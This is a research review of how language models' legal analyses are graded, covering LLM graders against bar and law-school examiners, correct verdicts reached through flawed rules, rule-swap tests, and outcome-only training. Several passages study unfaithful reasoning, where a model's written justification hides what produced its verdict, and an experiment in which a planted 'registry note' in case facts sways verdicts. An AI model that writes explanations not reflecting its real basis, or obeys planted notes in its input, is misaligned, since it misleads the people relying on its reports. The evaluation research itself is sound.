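A serious objection to using a court's opinion as an answer key is that a judgment can be right on grounds the court never gave. American appeals courts may affirm a lower court's judgment on such grounds, and judges on one panel often agree on the outcome for different reasons. A model that reaches the right outcome by another valid route has made no mistake, but a grader comparing its answer with the court's opinion will mark issues as missing.

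LEGIT's choice of cases addresses part of this objection. The researchers removed criminal cases, and also judgments with terms such as "negligence rate" or "compensation for pain and suffering", where the judge has discretion over the result. They also instructed the lawyers, in guidelines printed in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, to accept any argument legally equivalent to the one in the tree. For example, if a plaintiff argued that a penalty was too harsh because the violation was minor and unintentional, an answer that only asks whether the penalty was too harsh still gets credit for raising the issue.

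A valid argument that differs from the court's earns no credit. The formula doesn't deduct points for extra arguments, so the model loses only the points it would have earned on the court's issues. The formula also doesn't penalize false statements about anything outside the tree.

The choice of cases also leaves room for disagreement about evidence. The law may require the insurer to pay if the insured choked, but it doesn't determine how much weight a paramedic's notes deserve. Another judge might have found them convincing, as o3 did. There is still a good argument that o3 made a legal error and didn't just read the evidence differently. The beneficiaries had to prove choking, the post-mortem had left the cause open, and "natural to assume" is a weak basis for concluding that they had proved it. But that argument rests on the burden of proof, and the court's disagreement with o3 would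 not be enough on its own to show a legal error.

Raina and colleagues accept the objection more openly. They rank sound reasoning above a correct prediction, and point out that a model can differ from the Court because a case is ambiguous or the Court knew more. But their students still rated each step by comparing it with the Court's version, so a good argument that the Court didn't use could lose points.

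One of the cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerns printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court settled the second step, lawfulness, in a sentence or two because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4 hadn't seen the parties' submissions and couldn't know that. With the expert's steps in its prompt, it analyzed the question at length and wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. It would be unfair to mark that as an error only because the Court said otherwise.

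The model also moved on to the remaining steps without settling whether the interference was lawful. If it was unlawful, that alone was a violation, and the model should have said so. A reader can see this fault without knowing what the Court decided.

Shi and colleagues write that they cared most about whether the analysis was sound, because legal reasoning rarely has a single correct answer, but their rubrics are lists of specific points. In the lottery case, the model challenged a receipt on the ground of fraud and lost points for not also considering serious misunderstanding, a separate ground. If fraud was enough to defeat the receipt, a practicing lawyer might call that answer incomplete but hardly wrong.

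The objection is strongest when a model misses an issue. It is weaker when a model reaches the opposite result from the court on a question the parties argued, because then at least one of them is wrong unless the evidence was close. It does not apply to invented facts, misquoted statutes or reasoning that contradicts itself. None of the three studies reports these groups separately for answers with the right outcome.

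Lawyers could separate them with a modest amount of work. The seven lawyers who checked LEGIT went through 300 issues twice in under 13 hours in total. At that pace, one lawyer could check a model's answers to all 300 test cases, about 2,000 issues, in roughly 45 hours. Deciding whether each departure from the court is an error or a valid alternative would take longer, but only answers with the right order would need it.

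## Can a language model reliably grade another model's legal analysis?

With a detailed rubric and a model solution, the best language models can come close to a human examiner's overall mark for a legal essay. It is much less certain that they notice when a correct conclusion rests on a misapplied rule. In one study, trained examiners disagreed about how to grade correct answers that left out the decisive legal provision, and nearly all the models graded like the more lenient examiners.

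Most recent estimates of how often correct conclusions rest on flawed rule application depend on model graders, because hiring lawyers to grade large samples costs too much. The civil procedure study, BenGER, LEXam and LEGIT all used model graders, so any bias in the graders carries over into their results.

### What agreement figures measure

Researchers usually check a model grader by comparing its marks with a human's. The simplest measure is correlation, which shows whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together. If a professor gives three essays 4, 8 and 12 points and a model gives them 8, 12 and 16, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each of the model's marks is four points too high.

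Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also counts the distance between the marks:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks for the same essay) / (average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

Here the first average is 16 and the second is about 37, so QWK is 1 − 16/37, or about 0.57. Squaring makes a gap of four points count sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can handle more than two graders.

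Estimating a flawed share requires something more specific, because a grader can make two kinds of error. It can pass an analysis that contains a mistake, or it can fail one that is sound. Call the true flawed share F, the fraction of flawed analyses that the grader catches c, and the fraction of sound analyses that it wrongly fails a. Then:

measured flawed share = c × F + a × (1 − F)

Suppose a model reaches 100 correct verdicts, 10 of them through flawed analysis. A grader catches 7 of those 10 but also wrongly fails 9 of the 90 sound analyses. It therefore reports that 16% of the analyses are flawed, when the true figure is 10%, and more than half of its flags are wrong. Yet it agrees with a careful lawyer on 88 of the 100 answers. A grader that passed every answer would agree with the lawyer on 90 and report no flawed analyses.

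If lawyers measure c and a on a sample, anyone can correct the result by solving for F:

F = (measured share − a) / (c − a)

An overall agreement figure gives neither c nor a, and most studies report only overall agreement.

### Right conclusions without the decisive provision

The Thai bar examination's grading regulation suits this problem unusually well. The examiner first decides whether the final answer matches the official one, then judges the reasoning. Each combination of answer and reasoning has its own range of points out of 10.

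| Reasoning | Final answer matches | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | (no such tier) |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | (no such tier) |

A right answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point, less than a wrong answer with good reasoning. But on BenGER's short questions, the right verdict alone earns 40 of 100 points.

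In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers. The answers came from a mock exam taken by 42 law students and legal practitioners and by eight models. Every grader had the question, the regulation and the official answer.

The three examiners agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.36, while three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) agreed at 0.77. Both figures are rough because they are based on 15 answers, and the 95% interval for the examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Almost all of the difference came from one question. On the other two, both groups reached 0.75.

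In that question, a company called Jipatha Electricals has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the government has not yet published it in the Royal Gazette. Two former directors order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them for themselves. The seller can still demand the price from the company. Under section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code, a company can't avoid liability to a seller who acted in good faith by arguing that its directors lacked authority.

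Three of the answers reached the right conclusion but, according to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, never named section 1023/1. The table shows the marks out of 10.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

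Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable and commented that C2 "reaches the right conclusion by a wrong route". Examiners B and C thought that the answers contained the idea of good faith and lacked only the section number. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three answers an average of 5 or more. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A's marks, with an average of 2.33, but it still gave C1 a 5.5.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings as legitimate, because the regulation doesn't specify how serious such an omission is. But a researcher who counts flawed analyses has to choose one. On A's reading, all three answers reach the right verdict through a flawed analysis, while on the other reading perhaps none do. A panel of models would nearly always give the second result, and the models' high agreement would make it look more certain than it is.

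The examiners' scoring may have widened the split. Part (a), on the refrigerators, was worth 5 of the 10 points. Part (b) asked about an order the new directors had placed, and C1 answered it correctly, with reasoning close to the official solution. Under the regulation, examiners must score each issue first, so A's mark of 1 for the whole of C1 is hard to explain. If A had given nothing for (a) and 4 points for (b), the gap to B would have been three points instead of six. The models also had to give one tier and one score for the whole answer.

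The models' written comments are also unreliable descriptions of the answers. Claude wrote that C2 relied on section 1023/1, while Gemini wrote that C2 did not name it. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro credited C1 with citing sections 1022 and 1023, but the published translation of C1 cites only section 66, on a company's purposes. Examiner A made a similar comment, so the graders may have meant the substance of those sections.

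Researchers should read a model grader's comments as well as its scores. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three answers 7.5 or 8 points, higher than every examiner on two of them and equal to the highest examiner on the third. In its comments, it regularly noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but it still put the answer in the tier for good reasoning because the conclusion was right. A researcher who used only its scores would estimate the share of answers with flawed reasoning at close to zero.

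### The same mark for opposite verdicts

The graders disagreed about the conclusion itself on another answer, C4, which concerns three partners who run a grilled chicken business. One of them buys chicken for 100,000 baht over the objections of the other two. The purchase is part of the partnership's ordinary business, so the supplier can demand the whole sum from any of the three. The rule that a partner may not sign a contract over another partner's objection applies only among the partners.

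Examiner A gave C4 zero points. Examiner B gave it 4 and wrote that it failed to reach the right conclusion about whom the supplier could claim against. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave it 4, but they rated the conclusion as right and the reasoning as only somewhat acceptable. Claude's comment described the conclusion as "sufficiently aligned" with the official one. GPT-5.4 Pro also accepted the conclusion and gave 5.5.

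Examiner B, Claude and Gemini all gave C4 the same mark, so comparing marks would show perfect agreement, although B thought the verdict was wrong and the two models thought it was right. The examiners did not record their tiers, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues inferred them from the comments. If the models' grades were used to estimate the share of correct verdicts that rest on flawed reasoning, C4 would be wrongly counted as a correct verdict, probably one with weak reasoning. C4 was the only one of the 15 answers where the models and the examiners split in this way, so the study can't show how common the mistake is.

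### Marks for whole essays

In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested whether 27 models could reproduce the overall grades of essays by German law students. The essays were 71 solutions to a criminal law case and 16 to a public law case. The models graded on the German scale of 0 to 18 with four kinds of prompt: minimal instructions, or detailed instructions with a rubric, a sample solution, or both.

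The table gives the QWK between four of the models and the human grades.

| Model | Criminal law, minimal prompt | Criminal law, rubric and solution | Public law, minimal prompt | Public law, rubric and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

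The rubric usually helped more than the sample solution. In criminal law, GPT-5 reached 0.56 with only the rubric and 0.39 with only the solution. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that the rubric shows how many points each part is worth, which a grader would otherwise have to guess from the solution.

But a rubric and solution don't make every model a good grader. GPT-5.1 did worse with them than without them, and far worse than its predecessor, GPT-5. GPT-4o, which graded all the answers in the civil procedure study and belonged to LEXam's panel, stayed below 0.5 even with full guidance. It may have graded better in those two studies, which used different tasks and prompts, but its low scores here are a reason to check its grading there.

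GPT-5's agreement score of 0.91 in public law equals the score between the course instructor and human assistants who used the same rubric. Al Zubaer and colleagues call the public law result preliminary because it rests on 16 solutions to a single case. GPT-5 still gave public law marks at least two points too high about 27% of the time. In criminal law, it was off by two or more points, in either direction, 58% of the time. A two-point error matters on a scale where 4 points is a pass and the average essay earned about 7.

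It isn't clear why criminal law was harder to grade. Students wrote the criminal law solutions at home over several months, and the solutions averaged about 6,600 words, compared with 1,500 for the public law exam. The criminal law rubric was also weaker evidence of what the instructor wanted, because another legal expert wrote it afterwards.

Combining graders helped in some cases. With a rubric and a solution, three large open-weight models reached 0.88 in public law when their median mark was used, while the best of the three reached 0.79 alone. For three smaller models, taking the lowest mark worked better than taking the median. LEXam's panel also takes the lowest mark, but these results suggest that the best way to combine marks depends on how harsh the individual models are.

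American exams show a similar benefit from rubrics. Al Zubaer and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, *Grading Machines*, in which GPT-5 graded 205 student submissions from four law school finals. The correlation between its marks and the professors' was as high as 0.93 with a detailed rubric and 0.80 without explicit guidance. These figures aren't directly comparable with the German QWK figures because they are the best results, and because correlation doesn't detect marks that are consistently too high.

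Students wrote all the essays in both studies. Model-written essays may be harder to grade, since BenGER's grader agreed less with humans on them than on human-written essays. Both studies also compared only total marks, and the answer about the chicken purchase shows that a matching total can mean little.

### An official jury and an automatic examiner

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared how a model and the official examiners graded judgments that models had written. The models were taking the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment in a case, and each part is worth 100 points.

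GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, took the exam soon after the human candidates, and the researchers did not know the questions in advance. All three models could search a database of laws and past decisions. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, mainly because request limits let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions in time. None of the models passed the written part.

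Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade written answers under criteria from the official documents:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Use of the right legal provisions | 30 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 |
| Structure of the judgment | 20 |
| Wording of the ruling | 10 |
| Legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style | 10 |

GPT-4o's marks often diverged from the jury's. The models' weaknesses included wrong citations, invented content and poor argument. Karp and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace independent examiners in this field.

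A grader that doesn't know the law or can't look it up can easily miss a wrong citation. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the criteria, the scoring instructions and the answer. They list neither the relevant provisions nor a reference judgment among the materials in the request. GradeLegal tested a similar setup, with a rubric but no solution, and GPT-4o's agreement with the human grades was 0.11 in criminal law and 0.28 in public law.

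The Polish result is useful because official examiners graded the models' work by the standard they apply to people. But it covers only one exam, three models as candidates and an examiner model from 2024, which is too little evidence to support the paper's title. A newer grader given a reference judgment for comparison might have done much better.

### When the reasoning changes the grader's mind

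A grader without the official answer must decide for itself whether the verdict is right, and the reasoning it reads can influence that decision. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using general knowledge and math questions, not legal ones. A judge model had to say whether an answer was correct, either from the answer alone or with the reasoning that had led to it.

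The table covers 500 factual questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered with 23% accuracy. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. Here they are shares of the wrong answers or of the right answers, to match the two error rates above.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
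|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The small judge accepted almost any answer that came with an explanation. Reading the reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better at catching wrong answers, but also made it reject nearly half of the right ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after reading it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's wrong answers came with especially plausible reasoning.

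Another experiment padded the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39% when they came at the end. The answers had not changed, so GPT-4o's judgments depended partly on how smoothly the text read.

Correct conclusions with flawed reasoning are the hardest case for a language model grading legal analysis. The grader may mark the conclusion wrong because the reasoning is flawed, so the answer is not counted among the correct ones. It may also mark the reasoning sound because the conclusion is correct. Both errors lower the measured share of correct conclusions that rest on flawed reasoning. Giving the grader an answer key prevents the first error but may encourage the second.

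Tu and colleagues also doubt that a model can check reasoning if it can't tell whether the answer is right, since checking every step is harder. That seems convincing for a judge working alone, but a grader with a reference solution has an easier job. The Thai study offers slight evidence that legal ability still helps, though only eight models both sat the exam and graded it, which is too few to settle the question. Of those eight, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the highest exam scores, and their marks also correlated most strongly on average with those of examiners B and C. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they measure how much closer a model is to B and C than to A.

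### Conditions for usable grades

The grader should first have the official answer, so that it can compare the verdict with a fixed standard. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld it from their three leading models, agreement among the models fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Without the grading regulation, it fell to 0.57. These drops show how much the models relied on the materials, but models can agree and still be wrong. The answer about the chicken purchase also shows that a model can misjudge a loosely worded conclusion even when it has the official answer. Asking candidates to end with a fixed option or a yes or no would avoid that.

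The rubric needs to assign points to particular elements and state what happens when one is missing. For the refrigerator question, one line would have been enough: "part (a) earns at most 2 of 5 points without the good-faith exception in section 1023/1, whether by name or in substance." The examiners might have disagreed about the number of points, but they would have had to agree on one before grading.

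Asking a separate question about each issue helps because a strong part of an answer can't hide a weak one. LEGIT's graders agreed far more when they scored issue by issue than when they gave one overall mark. Models can also do well on narrow legal questions. In the Polish study, GPT-4.1 checked formal requirements of an appeal, such as whether a representative had filed it, with 98.6% average accuracy on yes-or-no points in 101 cases. Some of those points had the same answer in almost every case (only 4% of the appeals were late), which made high accuracy easier to reach. Separate questions don't eliminate leniency, since GPT-4.1 agreed with fewer than a third of the gaps that LEGIT's lawyers found.

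Under these conditions, a strong model can rank systems by the average quality of their analysis. To estimate what share of right answers rest on flawed analysis, researchers also need to measure, on answers with the right verdict, how often the grader fails sound analyses and how often it misses flawed ones. BenGER's grader, for example, flagged 3.6% of right answers for weak subsumption. If it caught every flawed analysis but wrongly failed 3% of the sound ones, the true share would be about 0.6%. If it never failed a sound analysis but caught only a third of the flawed ones, the true share would be about 11%.

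## Why can a wrong analysis still end in the right verdict?

Graders disagree about how often models reach the right verdict through a flawed analysis, but there is little doubt that it happens. When a rule requires several elements, one failed element is enough for a "no", so a mistake about another may not change the verdict. A model may also have learned a shortcut that usually agrees with the rule, or its written analysis may have had little to do with its verdict. Its training may have rewarded right verdicts whatever the reasons. There is good evidence for shortcuts, but much less that training on verdicts causes flawed analysis, because few studies compare it with other kinds of training.

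### One failed element is enough

Sophia's $34,000 claim met one element of the diversity rule and failed the other. Suppose a model decides 100 cases like hers, judges each element separately, and gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. On average, its answers will look like this.

| Are the parties diverse? (true answer: yes) | Is the amount sufficient? (true answer: no) | Verdict | Cases |
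|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Right | 81 |
| No (error) | No | Right | 9 |
| No (error) | Yes (error) | Right | 1 |
| Yes | Yes (error) | Wrong | 9 |

The verdict is right in 91 cases and the analysis is clean in 81, so the flawed share is 10 / 91, or 11%.

Suppose a model decides 100 times whether a case meets the requirements for diversity jurisdiction, and it judges each of the two elements, diverse parties and a sufficient amount in controversy, correctly 90% of the time, independently. If the case meets both elements, the model reaches the right verdict only when it judges both correctly, so all 81 right verdicts have sound analyses. If the case fails both, the model needs to spot only one failure to reach the right verdict. It then gets 99 verdicts right with only 81 sound analyses, so about 18% of the right verdicts rest on a flawed analysis.

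The model's error rate is the same in all of these cases, so the measured flawed share depends partly on which cases the testers chose. On a test with equal numbers of cases that meet both elements and cases like Sophia's, this model's flawed share would be about 6% (10 of 172 right verdicts). The share is larger for rules with more elements. With five elements, one of which isn't met, the same error rate gives 93% right verdicts, 59% clean analyses and a flawed share of 37%.

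Some rules are met if any one of several grounds applies, so a model can correctly answer "yes" even when it relies on the wrong ground. For example, models found that a telemarketer had broken a federal rule but cited the wrong subsection.

In nine of the ten flawed analyses in the table, the model still finds that the amount is too small, which is enough to support the verdict. Suppose instead that the model always checks diversity first and stops at the first failed element. In 10 cases out of 100 it wrongly finds that the parties are not diverse and answers "no jurisdiction". The verdicts are still right 91% of the time and the flawed share is still 11%, but now in all ten flawed analyses the mistake is the only support for the verdict.

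Real errors probably aren't independent. GPT-4o's mistakes on the civil procedure questions tended to occur in the same answers. When errors occur together, verdict accuracy can be even higher. If the model in the table always made both errors or neither, it would get every verdict right, but 10% of its analyses would still be wrong.

A model can also guess the right verdict when there are only a few to choose from. Suppose it analyzes 60 of 100 questions soundly and guesses on the other 40. On yes-or-no questions it guesses about 20 of the 40 correctly, so 20 of its 80 right verdicts (25%) come from guessing. If it reasons equally well on questions with more options, that share falls to 8 of 68 (12%) with five options and about 2% with 32.

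### Learning part of a rule

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, showed long before chatbots that a system can score about 99% on a legal test while ignoring a third of the rule. He invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to satisfy six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
2. have paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years;
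3. be married to the patient;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or beyond it if the spouse is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks, programs that adjust internal weights to fit examples, on 2,400 made-up applications for a benefit. Half the applicants were entitled to it. On 2,000 new applications, the networks were right between 98.75% and 99.25% of the time.

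He then took applicants who met every condition except possibly the age condition and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved nearly everyone, including children. The third network's decisions depended somewhat on age, but its threshold was far too low. All three ignored the distance condition.

The networks could score so well because most of the ineligible applicants failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon included 1,200 ineligible applicants in such a set, designing 200 to fail each condition and filling in their other details at random. A network that applied only the marriage condition would reject the 200 applicants designed to fail it, plus the roughly half of the other 1,000 who happened not to be married to the patient. By his calculation, a network that applied four conditions would wrongly approve only about 25 of the 1,200. Since it would also approve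 every eligible applicant, its overall score would be about 99%.

When he tested the networks on applicants who failed exactly one condition, their scores fell to between 72% and 77%.

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and got nearly the same results, about 99% on the ordinary test and 71–73% on the harder one. Training on 50,000 applications instead of 2,400 raised the score on the harder test only to 81–83%. A network that had learned four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would also score 83% on that test, because it would approve every entitled applicant and reject four out of every six others. So a lack of data was not the main problem, as the extra examples were mostly as easy as the old ones.

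Steging and colleagues found the same thing with a real legal rule. Under the Dutch civil code, a duty to repair damage depends on several conditions, including imputability, which means that the law attributes the wrongful act to the person. They reduced the rule to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples classified 98% to 99% of new cases correctly. But the largest networks still predicted a duty to repair damage in 87.5% of cases that met every condition except imputability. With 5,000 training examples, enough to cover the possible cases, the networks made almost no mistakes.

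These networks are tiny and never processed a statute or produced an analysis, so the comparison with language models is only an analogy. Still, calling nearly every out-of-court statement hearsay, as GPT-3.5 came close to doing in LegalBench, is the same kind of shortcut.

Bench-Capon also asked whether real cases would be as easy as his first set. People probably apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real ineligible applicants may fail just one or two conditions. He thought this plausible but uncertain, since it assumes that applicants roughly understand the rules. The argument seems stronger for cases that reach a court. Parties with hopeless claims often settle or give up, so the remaining cases should be harder to decide correctly with a shortcut than a random sample would be.

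### Changing the rule

Researchers can change the rule in a language model's prompt and check whether the verdict changes with it. If Congress lowered the federal threshold to $20,000, Sophia could sue in federal court. A model given this new threshold that still answered "no jurisdiction" would be relying on the statute it memorized in training.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, invented statutes with nonsense words so that GPT-3 could not answer from memory. In one of them, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or parkinse. Section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any portle or frestes. The question is whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle.

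GPT-3 restated all three definitions almost word for word, then wrote that section 1001(b) applies to Alexis because she is a portle. That doesn't follow, because portles appear only in section 1001(c), and nothing in GPT-3's analysis connects them to section 1001(b).

GPT-3 correctly answered 78% of the questions about the simplest statutes. The answer to half of them was "yes", so guessing would have got 50%. But GPT-3 favored "yes". In 9,000 questions with nonsense words, about 97% of its errors were answering "yes" when the correct answer was "no". It was right on nearly every question where the section applied, but on only about half of those where it didn't.

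That makes its correct "yes" answers hard to interpret. If the question had been about section 1001(c), a model that tends to say yes would have given the right verdict, even though it saw the same definitions and skipped the same inference. In an experiment like this one, correct "no" answers are better evidence that the model traced the definitions.

The experiment is a limited test of reasoning. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, GPT-3's score on the simplest statutes rose from 78% to 100%, so it may have partly misunderstood what "applicable" meant. On the most complex statutes, it still scored only 81% with examples. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so these figures are not a reliable guide to current models.

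Sometimes a legislature actually changes the rule. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) audited three AI services on 60 contract law cases. Ten involved specific relief, such as a court order to carry out a contract, and a 2018 amendment to the Indian statute that governs it. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got all the cases right in two sets of ten on older doctrines, such as offer and acceptance, but only seven of the ten on specific relief. On those ten, Perplexity got six right and Meta AI got five.

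The audit attributes the errors to a tendency to reproduce the law as it stood before the amendment. Ten cases are too few to measure how strong that tendency is, and the questions may have been harder for other reasons. But the explanation is plausible, since most of the case law that a model could have been trained on predates 2018. A model that applies the old law will still reach the right verdict whenever the old and new rules give the same result. Some of the seven correct answers could have been reached this way, and the accuracy score counts them in full.

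*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) applied the idea to regulatory compliance, where a model decides whether conduct breaks a rule in its prompt. The researchers deleted the rule, replaced it with another, or negated it. Across five models and 20 domains, many correct verdicts hardly changed.

A model can have good reasons to keep its verdict after researchers delete the rule's text. If a company sells its patients' medical records to an advertiser, the model might reasonably expect a violation under almost any privacy rule. It may also know the real rule and apply it correctly without the text. Negating the rule is a more demanding test, because a model that follows its instructions should then usually reverse its verdict.

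The study partly answers this objection by looking separately at cases where the rule decides the outcome. In those cases, sensitivity to the rule rose sharply, with scores for swapped rules between 0.73 and 1.00. So the models could follow the rule when the outcome depended on it, but in many other cases they reached the right verdict without it, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

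The pattern also appeared on LegalBench and on ContractNLI, a set of questions about confidentiality agreements, although sensitivity was three to four times higher there than on the compliance data. *Verdict Without the Rule* warns against applying a sensitivity score from one dataset to another. It also tested two ways of helping models on the cases where they were least sensitive to the rule, but neither reliably improved accuracy and one measurably reduced it.

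### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

A written analysis is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the verdict. If it isn't faithful, a grader can misjudge the model's reasoning in two ways. The model may reach its verdict by sound reasoning but explain it incorrectly, and the grader will then count a flaw that had no effect on the verdict. Or the model may use a shortcut and write a correct explanation, which the grader will pass.

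Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favors option B. They check whether the model switches to B and whether its reasoning mentions the remark. According to *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), an early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that similar influences can change models' answers, which the models then justify without disclosing the influence. The paper also cites 2026 work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found after-the-fact justifications even in frontier models. These studies concern general reasoning, so Sadhu and colleagues designed a test for law.

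One study gave a model the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated one article of the Convention, then asked the same question about a different article. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, that plainly raises an issue under Article 8, on private life, but not obviously under Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. If the model's verdict depends on the article, it should often change when the article does.

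They ran similar swaps on US Supreme Court opinions and confidentiality agreements, using seven models that anyone can download, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt told the models to name the legal authority they relied on. Depending on the model and the task, they named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers. The verdict changed much less often:

| Task | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
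|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases and Supreme Court opinions | The article, or the area of law, in the question | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The obligation in the question | 43% to 50% |
| Matching a US case to its holding | The name of the precedent in the text | 0% to 22% |

These figures overstate the problem, because the same verdict can be right under both articles. If a state violated neither, "no violation" is correct both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore separately examined the pairs whose correct answers differ. For confidentiality agreements, there were only 12 such pairs per model. A perfect model would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the six models changed theirs in 50% to 67%.

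If two questions have opposite correct answers and a model answers both the same way, one of its verdicts must be right. Suppose a model is given 12 such pairs, in which changing the obligation changes the correct answer. If it changes its verdict in 6 pairs and is right each time, it gets 12 right verdicts from those pairs and 6 from the other pairs. A third of its right verdicts then come from pairs in which changing the obligation didn't change its answer. If it changes its verdict in 8 pairs, the share is a fifth, and it is higher if some of the changed verdicts are wrong. Some of these right verdicts may rest on sound analysis, with an ordinary mistake on the other question, but we can't tell from the verdicts alone which ones do and which come from a habit of saying yes.

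The last row of the table is weaker evidence. The researchers replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone, so a lawyer who could work out the holding from that text would also ignore the change. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant.

Swapping the article changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of the human rights cases. Some of those changes were noise, because rewording the question alone changed the verdict in 14% to 23% of the same cases.

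Sadhu and colleagues tested whether the models settled on a verdict before they cited any law. They decoded each model's internal state at the end of every sentence and estimated which verdict it was leaning toward. They never found a model that had settled before naming the authority. However, they point out that their method might have been unable to detect an earlier decision, because the models typically named the authority in their first sentence and the measurements began only at the end of it.

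Sadhu and colleagues ran a partial hint experiment by adding a fake "registry note" to the facts of human rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation. The five models tested gave the verdict in the note 73% to 96% of the time. They emphasize this figure, but it includes cases where the model would have found a violation anyway. The note changed the verdict in 19% to 41% of cases, which is a better measure of its influence and still worrying. A full hint experiment would also record how often the analysis cited the note as a reason for the verdict.

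With only 30 cases for each model and task, most of these results could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. The models are also small by current standards, though size didn't obviously help. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdicts more than any other on the Supreme Court task but was unremarkable on human rights cases.

*RFEval* (2026) plants faulty reasoning instead of a hint. For legal questions, the planted text contains one or two subtle flaws, such as applying a criminal standard in a civil case, overlooking a crucial fact or misreading an element of a rule. The text must not state an answer or signal the flaw. If a model builds on it and still reaches the right verdict without correcting the mistake, its written reasoning can't fully explain the verdict. The correct verdict then counts against the model's faithfulness, although a user would probably still welcome it.

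### Rewarding only the verdict

Outcome-only training would reward all 91 right verdicts in the first table equally, including the ten with an error in the analysis.

Outcome-only training can even favor the error. In cases like Sophia's, where the parties are diverse but the claim is too small, a model that wrongly finds the parties not diverse is rewarded every time, because its verdict is "no" whatever it decides about the amount. A model that correctly finds them diverse is rewarded only 90% of the time, because it sometimes misjudges the amount. When both elements are met, the same error always loses the reward. So if the training set contained only these two kinds of case, a habit of finding parties "not diverse" would earn more reward only if more than 90% of the claims were too small. With a more ordinary mix, outcome-only training discourages the habit, but the cases where the error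 is hidden don't help correct it.

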